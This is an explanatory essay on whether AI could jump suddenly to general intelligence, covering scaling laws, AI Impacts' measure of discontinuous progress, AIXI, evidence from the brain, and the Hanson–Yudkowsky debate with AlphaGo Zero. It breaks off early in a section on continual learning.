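# Could AI leap suddenly to general intelligence? Conceptual breakthroughs and emergence in large models

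## Narrow systems, general systems and how a jump is measured

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether its abilities will keep growing gradually or will at some point leap. Those who expect a leap describe two ways it could happen. Somebody could find a new idea that turns a collection of specialised techniques into a system able to learn almost anything a person can. Or developers could make the existing kind of system larger until, at some size, it does things that smaller versions could not do at all. The history of inventions and the nature of intelligence are relevant to judging the first possibility, and experiments on models of increasing size are relevant to the second.

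A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one kind of task. The usual example is a Go program, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo took a board position as input and produced a move, and it could not play chess or translate a sentence. Its successor AlphaZero was broader, since it learned Go, chess and shogi by one method, but it was still limited to board games.

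General intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to learn and carry out most intellectual tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come much closer to it than any Go program. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model whose basic training was to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Without specific training for exams, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam and got 86% on the theory test for certified sommeliers. However, it placed below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and it did not learn from experience. Because its range was broad but its ability very uneven, generality is better treated as a matter of degree.

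GPT-4 is now an old model, and in December 2026 the leading systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the time horizon of public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On tasks whose answers a program can check, the time horizon is still growing exponentially. Models' judgement lags behind, though. Staff at METR, the non-profit that ran the tests, asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

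### Training, loss and scale

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process reduces the loss, a measure of prediction error equal to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of one tenth.

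Scale covers three quantities: the size of the model (its number of parameters), the amount of training data, and the computation, or compute, that goes into training. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to scale. For compute C it has the form

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where a, b and c are positive constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. The constant c is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some error. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) accordingly splits the loss into an irreducible part, c, and a reducible part that shrinks with scale. If one subtracts the floor and plots what remains against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the points fall roughly on a straight line of slope −b.

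The exponent b is small, so the loss falls slowly and steadily even when spending on compute rises sharply. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which used a simpler curve without a floor, estimated b at about 0.054 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12%, and halving the loss takes roughly 375,000 times the compute.

It is also predictable, within limits. OpenAI fitted the formula above to small training runs, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately forecast the model's final loss shortly after its main training run began. But the law is an observation that nobody has derived from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Researchers are still studying why loss follows a power law. *On the origin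 of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines the popular suggestion that the pattern comes from power laws already in the data, such as word frequencies. The 2020 language-model study also found that, in its own equations, the data needed for efficient training grows too slowly to support the predicted loss. If extended far enough, the equations contradict each other, so the predictions must fail somewhere before that point.

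The larger gap is between loss and ability, because loss averages over every kind of text, while people care about particular things a model can do. These abilities are sometimes predictable too. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The forecast was good, although it left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest group. Other tasks were harder to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

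The best-known illustration comes from Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. They argue that such a jump can coexist with a smooth loss because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. Daily weather is likewise harder to predict than a seasonal average. This explains how the two are compatible but not why addition in particular should improve late and fast, and they say it is not clear when or why this happens.

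Abilities can also keep improving with model size after the loss has begun to flatten. In the 2020 work on the irreducible loss, models learned to generate images and then had to classify them. Their classification improved smoothly with size, even where the generative loss had begun to flatten near its floor.

### Moving along the curve and changing it

The formula separates the two kinds of leap. More scale increases C, which moves the system along a fixed curve. A new idea changes the curve by lowering a or c, raising b, or replacing the whole method so that the old curve no longer applies.

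Lowering a or c gives a one-time gain, while raising b gives a gain that grows with scale. If b doubled from 0.054 to 0.108, ten times the compute would cut the loss by 22% instead of 12%. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), recent studies find that most published improvements to models and training shift the error without changing the exponent. An idea that suddenly produced general intelligence would have to be of a rarer kind than these. This is weak evidence against expecting one soon, because people who believe in such an idea never assumed it was common.

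The distinction appears in older arguments too. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a review by the research group AI Impacts, considers the argument that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm. If nobody has found that algorithm, finding it could produce a jump. But if today's methods already contain it, the remaining task is probably to gather enough hardware, which would ordinarily lead to gradual progress.

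A new idea and an increase in scale can arrive together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress in algorithms depends on scale, because some new algorithms only emerge once training runs are large enough. If ability shot up after such a discovery, the idea and the hardware would each deserve part of the credit. Experimenters can separate the two effects in small models by varying one and holding the other fixed, but no company does this with its flagship model.

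The word "sudden" can also mislead because experiments on scale track changes across model size or compute, while histories of technology track them over time. GPT-3's jump in addition accuracy occurred between models of 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a factor of about 13. Whether people experience such a jump as abrupt depends on how fast developers cross the gap. If developers multiply training compute by five each year, an ability that appears over a tenfold range of compute takes about seventeen months to arrive, but it arrives overnight if one developer crosses that range in a single release.

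### Years of progress gained at once

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers a way to measure the size of a leap in any technology. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came.

Suppose a score rises 10 points a year and then leaps 60 points in one release. Sixty points at 10 points a year is six years of progress, so the release has gained about six years. In general,

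$$\text{years gained} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

The subtraction at the end is the reason for "about". If the release came a year after the previous record, one of the six years of progress was expected anyway, so the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a larger example, in which a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once does not count as a discontinuity, and neither does a company holding back its work for a year and then releasing a year's expected improvement at once.

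AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It also calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it. About a third of the 38 trends it examined contain a jump that is both large and robust, though it chose those trends because they looked likely to contain discontinuities. A six-year leap gets no label, and neither does the jump of just over five years that AI Impacts points to in chess program ratings in 2007.

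Those thresholds come from a study that covers pyramids, sailing ships and bridges, and they don't fit AI well. On METR's original plot, the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. Six years of progress at that rate, arriving at once, would be eighteen doublings, a factor of about 260,000. Such a jump would matter greatly to the people living through it but would still fall short of "moderate", so for AI the number of years is more useful than the label.

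The number of years of progress that a given release represents depends on how one extends the past trend. Suppose the score in the example was 40 a year before the release, 50 just before it and 110 just after. A straight line through the two earlier points gains 10 a year and reaches 110 after six years. Growth of 25% a year fits the same two points exactly and reaches 110 after about three and a half years. A hyperbola, a curve that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, also fits them exactly and reaches 110 after a little over two years.

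This happens with real data. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of 10 to 100 years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. If the trend is instead a hyperbola fitted to the record, no discontinuity exceeds ten years. A hyperbola also reduces the discontinuity for the steamship *Great Eastern* from around 400 years to 11 or 13. AI Impacts usually assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow something else, and does not search for better-fitting curves. This is sensible, because with enough freedom one can find a curve that explains away any jump, but it also means that some of the jumps on its list come from assuming the wrong trend.

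Nuclear weapons show how much the choice of curve can change the measured size of a leap. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, estimated that the first ones represented about 6,000 years of progress, measured in doublings. The explosive power of a given weight of material had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then it doubled more than eleven times. According to the underlying figures in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, it rose from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, then to about 4,500 times. A straight line through those numbers would make the leap equal to around three million years of progress. The choice of curve does not matter much to the conclusion here, since both results are enormous, but it matters a great deal for a leap of five or ten years.

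Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives from nuclear weapons, although its evidence is weak. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a huge leap for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have crossed faster by ship. It is also possible to invent a measure just to produce a jump. AI Impacts excludes such measures, giving the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered a particular grocery shop. AlphaZero is a harder case. Some people told AI Impacts that the program was a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts replied that it would first need to know whether anyone had been trying to improve on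 that measure before, which it had not investigated.

Jumps are harder to measure in AI because ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719 minutes. If every extra minute represented the same amount of ability, the step between them would be bigger than all previous AI progress, which Lewis takes as a reason to reject that assumption. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, or roughly five months of progress at one doubling every four months, before subtracting the time between the releases.

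One response is to combine many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, puts the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale, so that one odd test cannot produce a jump by itself. Lewis objects that the size of a step on such a scale comes from the statistical model used to combine the results. He argues that test results can show which of two systems is better but are a poor guide to how much better.

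Measuring a leap in years answers part of this objection, though it can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. If somebody doubles every score, the leap and the yearly rate both double, so the answer in years stays the same. Switching to a logarithmic axis doesn't change the answer either, as long as the trend line is converted in the same way. The answer can change when people fit a new straight line to the points on the logarithmic axis, because that line assumes exponential growth. Much of the disagreement over the right scale for AI is therefore the same disagreement about how to extrapolate.

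### Fast growth, acceleration and the first of a kind

Growth can be very fast without any discontinuity. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, but if it was already doubling at that pace, no point is ahead of the earlier trend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects continuous progress in this sense. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes his prediction that merely very powerful AI will precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and adds that the gap need not be years for progress to count as continuous. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process "would not strictly be a discontinuity", even if it looked like one to the people watching.

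Acceleration is a change in the slope of a trend, whereas a discontinuity is a break in its level. In land speed records, for example, the rate of progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet no single car was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that AI may be speeding up AI progress at the company by a factor of about two, which would make the trend steeper without a jump in its level.

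Discontinuities and sharp changes in the rate of progress often coincide. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Something similar may have happened in AI. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the best curve on three of four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The second line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Lewis suspects that part of the break comes from new tests that suited the reasoning models and appeared at about the same time.

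AI Impacts uses more than one data point to distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth. It keeps the old trend after a single point far above it. After two in a row, it accepts that growth has become faster and judges the next point against the new rate. A run of startling AI releases would therefore count as one or two discontinuities, and the rest would fit the new trend.

The formula doesn't give a useful answer for the first example of something. AI Impacts illustrates this with the Xootr, a brand of scooter. When the factory made the first one, the past rate of progress was zero, so the formula divides by zero and returns infinitely many years. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every new thing has a first example. The first generally intelligent system would take the count of such systems from zero to one in the same trivial way, however gradually its abilities had grown.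 The interesting question is whether some broader measure with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump at the same time.

Jumps that come with scale are often hard to measure. On many abilities called emergent, smaller models score zero or no better than guessing, so there is no past rate of improvement to extrapolate. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether such an ability appeared suddenly or had been growing below the level the test could detect.

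## Whether general intelligence rests on one compact method

The argument that a new idea could make AI leap to general intelligence has three premises:

1. A compact method for general intelligence exists, meaning a short, learnable set of principles that is sufficient for it.
2. Present AI systems lack this method.
3. Once somebody finds it, it works almost at once.

The argument for a sudden leap requires that a compact method for general intelligence exists, that nobody has found it yet, and that it would become useful soon after discovery. If the way companies train language models is already that method, there is nothing left to find. If the method takes thirty years of engineering to become useful, progress could be gradual. Evidence that a compact method exists therefore does not by itself support a leap.

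Proponents call the method a "simple core" or "secret sauce". *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that maps the disagreement, lists several claims that go under this name, including that intelligence has a short description, that people could understand how it works, and that researchers could specialise in it as engineers specialise in cars. The first claim could be true and the second false, since a short program can behave in ways that nobody understands. Sceptics think "intelligence" is more like "city", a word for a huge collection of things that nobody could build as a single product.

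### One theory in place of many techniques

Narrow systems illustrate the argument most clearly. A route planner searches a map, and a weather model predicts rain, but neither can do the other's work. Even the original AlphaGo combined several parts. One neural network proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead.

People seem to do the same few things whether they are playing Go, planning a holiday or designing an experiment. They gather information, predict the results of each option, search through the options and choose one. If one theory of decision-making and information processing covered all these steps, a program built on it might cope with any subject. Today's separate techniques would be special cases of that theory.

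Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained that this hope depends on how the things people do, such as studying physics or writing a memo, relate to the algorithms underneath. Each activity may need its own algorithm, so that reading the scientific literature and choosing a good research question are different engineering problems. Or perhaps the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight changes. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both possibilities and anything in between.

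Most earlier progress in AI had come from specialised work, but he saw deep learning (the training of large neural networks) as a sign of more general methods. In 2015, one system reached roughly human performance on many Atari games without separate tuning for each. He thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would let AI outperform people in many intellectual fields. He relied heavily on three friends who were early-career researchers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Still, the broad techniques have done well since then. Language models now use the same basic method to write code, translate and answer medical questions.

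### AIXI, a short definition that nobody can run

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an idealized agent that combines a theory of prediction with a theory of decision.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction starts with every computer program that could be producing the data, rules out those that contradict the data so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits. Suppose the data so far are 01010101. A program that alternates forever fits, and so does one that prints these eight digits and then only ones. If the first program takes 10 bits and the second takes 20, the first gets 1,024 times the weight, so the theory predicts that the next digit is almost certainly 0.

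AIXI applies this to an agent that can act. At each step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Each possible environment ν assigns a probability to the percepts that would follow from a series of actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the agent's overall expectation ξ as a weighted sum:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

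The sum covers an enormous class of environments, which includes every one that a program can simulate. The weights w are all positive, add up to at most 1, and favour simple environments. For an agent that lives for m steps, the choice of action is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \mid e_{<t} \parallel a_{1:m})$$

AIXI goes through every possible future up to step m, adds up the rewards in each, and multiplies the total by that future's probability given everything that has happened so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected total, assuming that it will also choose as well as possible at every later step.

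Those two lines cover learning, planning and choice, and neither contains anything specific to Go or to physics. The prediction half also has a guaranteed limit on its errors. If a predictor that already knew the true source of the data would make 10,000 errors, Solomonoff's method makes only on the order of 100 more. The guarantees for action are weaker. According to *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), it is plausible that combining two optimal theories gives an optimal agent, but the results are not strong enough to remove all doubt.

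AIXI's short definition does not settle the matter, because a problem can have a short definition without having a short practical method. A few lines are enough to define perfect chess, for example: follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick a move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. This definition is correct, but a player cannot use it because following every continuation would take far too long, so the difficulty of chess lies in playing well without the full search.

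The problem is worse with AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI in its standard form, with an unlimited future, is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can keep revising its answer and be sure of eventually settling on AIXI's choice. They construct a modified version that is limit computable because it accepts slightly less than the best possible reward, but nobody running it could tell when its answer had become a good one.

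Hutter also constructed a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It performs at least as well as any agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per decision, but it needs time proportional to t · 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 40,000 years for one decision, even if t were 1. AIXI is short because its definition ignores how much computation it needs, so we can't conclude from it that a practical method exists.

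*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a program able to learn to predict all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself, even with unlimited time, memory and data. The proof takes any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and builds a sequence by running the predictor at every step and writing down the opposite digit. The predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip its answer, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

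How much this matters depends on how general the method has to be. Legg's sequence is designed to defeat one predictor, and the world generally isn't. He also shows that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves, such as a long random string that repeats forever. People would presumably fail his test too, and general intelligence only requires learning most of the tasks that people can learn. A compact method could still do that, even though the theorem rules out one that learns everything.

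### The brain as evidence

Human brains show that general intelligence doesn't require infinite computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that they also show that the method behind it is fairly simple. He supports the idea of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" with the structure of the cortex, the size of the genome and the short time since humans and chimpanzees split. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, and he expects a future kind of AI that differs from language models.

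Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells. If nearly the same circuit learns to see, speak and plan, then one method can do very different jobs, including some that evolution cannot have prepared it for. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design their ancestors had on the African savannah.

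Nobody knows how the circuit works. Byrnes says that there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and that the simulations based on them are unimpressive toys. A circuit that looks uniform under a microscope can still carry out a complicated procedure. Byrnes also notes that the cortex works together with other structures, such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia. One commenter on his essay, who expects slower progress, thought the brain looked far more complex than a language model.

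The argument from the genome avoids some of this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on any theory of the cortex. Whatever evolution built into the brain must fit into human DNA, which holds about 750 megabytes of information. Much of that DNA probably does nothing, and only part of the remainder affects the brain, so the true figure for the brain is lower. Anything else an adult knows must come from experience.

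This is a good argument that the starting design is small compared with an adult mind, but it doesn't show that the design is a short set of principles. As plain text, 750 megabytes would fill more than a thousand long books, and even a hundredth of that would be a lot of detail for researchers to discover.

The genome also describes the brain before it has learned anything, so it should be compared with the code that trains a language model rather than with the trained model, and that code is also short. The same commenter estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the core of how modern language models work, though researchers took many years to work it out. If the genome is evidence that a compact learning procedure and a lot of experience can produce general intelligence, language models may be another example of this.

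Byrnes's remaining evidence is that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. A small change in the brain seems to have enormously expanded what the species could do. If evolution found that change by blind trial and error in a few million years, the change is perhaps not very complicated.

AI Impacts gives two replies. One is that evolution selected for surviving and getting on with others in the short term, not for science or engineering, and it's quite unclear that early humans were much better at this than their relatives. Human technical ability may have jumped because nothing had selected for it before. If developers had aimed at technical ability from the start, as AI companies do, they might have built something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse.

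The other reply is that people may owe their success to groups more than to individual brains. A person raised alone in a forest wouldn't invent farming, let alone rockets. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. If so, the change in each brain could have been modest. AI Impacts treats the matter as open, and would want to know which mental abilities are radically better in individual humans than in apes, and whether evolution was indirectly selecting for them.

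Even if individual brains did improve a great deal, several kinds of change could explain it. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes a description of the difference between humans and other primates as some mixture of new algorithms, better versions of old ones, bigger brains and other resources. The change might also have been a small missing component that made an existing, complicated system work. In that case, evolution would have finished quickly only because most of the system was already in place, and the system as a whole would not be compact.

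A long search that hasn't found a much better method is only modest evidence that none exists. People sometimes object that somebody would have found one by now, and Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large profit at stake. But he points out that it took surprisingly long for anybody to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

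### Whether generality is all or nothing

Some people expect a compact method for a more abstract reason. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A set of rules that just misses this property can't gain it from more memory, but even very simple rules can have it.

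Ruthenis thinks human thought crossed a similar line. People can form a concept of almost anything, treat the concept as a new object, and reason about it by its own rules, as when they think about a market instead of individual traders. Some systems are too complicated to hold in one head, but he regards that as a limit of quantity, which pen and paper can ease. He adds that any agent in a world bigger than its own mind would need the same ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

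The analogy with Turing-completeness shows that some important properties are all or nothing, but it is less clear that intelligence is one of them. Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory, and many trivial systems have it, including simple games of coloured squares that nobody would call intelligent. A physicist differs from such a game in how much each can work out in a reasonable time, which varies by degrees. Legg's theorem also suggests a scale with no upper limit, because a more complex predictor can always cover more. GPT-4's mixed record, passing a bar exam but doing badly at competitive programming, suggests the same.

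Ruthenis replies that the core of general intelligence might at first have little computing power, or that older habits might override it most of the time, so a new general system could look much like its predecessors. He notes that *Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for thousands of years before building civilisations. This is possible, but it makes the claim very hard to test. If a system with the core can behave almost exactly like one without it, gradual improvement in behaviour is compatible with both views.

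### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the longest public argument about compactness in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in 2011, and Hanson then summarised both positions in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He thought the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Architecture here means a mind's general design, as opposed to its content, the particular things it knows.

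Yudkowsky expected a few deep architectural insights to matter enormously, and he thought a team with the right ones could build a program that learned faster than the rest of the world combined. But in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) he had described intelligence as a complex system of specialised processes that depend on one another, so he didn't necessarily think of it as a single trick.

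Hanson lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor. Human reasoning has many specific flaws that a better design could remove. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees completely. Chimpanzees can't work as scientists. The invention of science led to progress in many fields. Researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture.

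Hanson answered each point. Scores on different tests could correlate because clever people marry each other, or because of some general feature of brain chemistry. The flaws may result from thinking quickly and with little effort. Science needed a large enough community of people in contact with one another, but no change in the brain. The priorities of a small research community are weak evidence of what works. Chimpanzees also can't do simple human jobs that they are clever enough for, because few animal species accept orders.

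His main reply was that humans won through culture, which is of little use until it is good enough to build on itself. Language and free hands took humans past that threshold, and chimpanzees could not copy the culture that resulted, so the large effect didn't need a large change in architecture.

Hanson also gave five reasons of his own for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

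1. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Very widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them, and intelligence covers an extremely wide range of tasks.
2. Whatever first appeared in humans did not immediately let more of them survive. It only made that capacity grow faster. Farming and industry did the same, and in all three cases the key seems to have been better ways of spreading innovations.
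3. Older AI researchers say that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
4. Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose design Yudkowsky most respected, concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. He went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of facts entered by hand.
5. Most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and most of the big recent ones came from combining many small contributions.

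The research on innovation is the strongest of these reasons, though it describes technologies in general and can't rule out an exception. The opinions of older researchers are weak evidence, since people whose field had disappointed them might well expect further disappointment. The argument from Cyc depended on Lenat being right, and Hanson admitted that Cyc still didn't learn fast.

### AlphaGo Zero

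In October 2017 DeepMind came close to testing the dispute with AlphaGo Zero, a simpler program than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. It used one network, instead of separate ones, to choose moves and judge positions. Its search was also simpler, and its only input was the positions of the stones, without the features that engineers had previously written by hand. According to Scientific American, it used four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had needed 48.

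The biggest change was that AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves, whereas earlier versions had started by studying thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had trained for just three days, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*.

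The commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated the pace from DeepMind's published graph. Between the 15th and 40th hours of training, the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 2,400 to 4,000. That took it from roughly the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. On the Elo scale, a gap of 1,600 points corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the stronger player. The commenter added that AI as a whole took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, so the three-day figure applies only to one training run.

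In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the result favoured his side of the debate over "foom", a very rapid rise in an AI's ability. On Hanson's view, centuries of human Go knowledge should have mattered, yet the program played better without it. Hanson's view also implied that one laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because adapting AI to a subject would need parts from many companies, but DeepMind had needed little from others. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go, unlike most of life, lets a program generate its own practice. But he had expected slower progress, which suggested to him that Hanson was further from the truth than he was.

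Hanson answered that computer science had always produced simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he had never claimed that researchers had found them all. Most useful software still combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. He thought the same would be true of general intelligence, because it has to cover about as many tasks as a whole economy does. *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes his description of the alternative view, that the team that finds the last simple tool gains a huge advantage. He disagreed with that view but accepted that "neither view can be easily and clearly proven wrong".

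AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky a little more than Hanson allowed, because it removed several specialised parts and played better. If that kept happening in increasingly broad fields, a compact method for general intelligence would look likely. But Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can replace human knowledge with millions of practice games. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, started by imitating human games.

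### Which predictions have held up

Hanson's point about hardware has held up best. The progress of the 2010s and 2020s depended on huge increases in computing power, much of it used for neural networks, a decades-old idea. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated how much hardware AI companies would buy.

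Hanson was also right that successful designs would converge and that teams would build on one another's work. Most leading systems now use variants of the transformer architecture, and one laboratory's improvement can often help its competitors. Yudkowsky had expected AI systems to differ so much that improvements to one would be hard to transfer to another. He also thought a small team might use a secret architectural insight to outrun everyone else. That has not happened so far, but he mainly expected it once AI was good enough to improve itself, so this prediction is not settled.

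Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, which Hanson had thought promising. Hand-written facts turned out to be a poor route to general ability. Yudkowsky was also closer than Hanson on the power of simple, general designs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo observed some years later that much of Yudkowsky's essay also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard architecture with a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. Hanson had expected general systems to need far more separate engineering. He also suggested in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, a forecast that now looks much too slow.

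Each of them was partly right about content. Hanson said that a capable mind would need a vast amount of knowledge, and language models do learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. But they acquire that knowledge through one general learning procedure, without anyone entering it fact by fact. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that his view could change if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system, especially evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains. The transformer is arguably such an innovation, though its success also depended on large amounts of data and hardware and many smaller improvements.

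Language models are therefore the best evidence so far that a compact learning method can produce broad ability, even though the resulting systems are huge and full of detail. This supports part of the breakthrough argument but weakens the case for a future leap, because companies already have that method. Anyone who still expects a new idea to cause a leap has to show that the current method lacks something essential.

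## Whether present AI systems lack an essential idea

Critics say language models do four things badly or not at all: keep learning after training, learn from few examples, create knowledge that goes beyond human text, and run long projects without help. These gaps support the breakthrough argument only if closing them takes a new idea, and more scale or ordinary engineering might be enough.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough for general intelligence. The survey records opinion before the mathematical results of 2026. Respondents could also have given that answer whether they expected a modest addition to language models or a completely different kind of AI.

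### Four gaps

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models don't have it. Their knowledge is in their parameters, or weights, which developers freeze when they release a model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up saved notes. If the user corrects a mistake, the weights don't change.

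If the weights are not frozen, however, new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large models. Companies limit the damage by mixing old training data with the new, or by training a small set of extra weights while keeping the original ones frozen. The extra weights can handle a small update but not a large change of skill.

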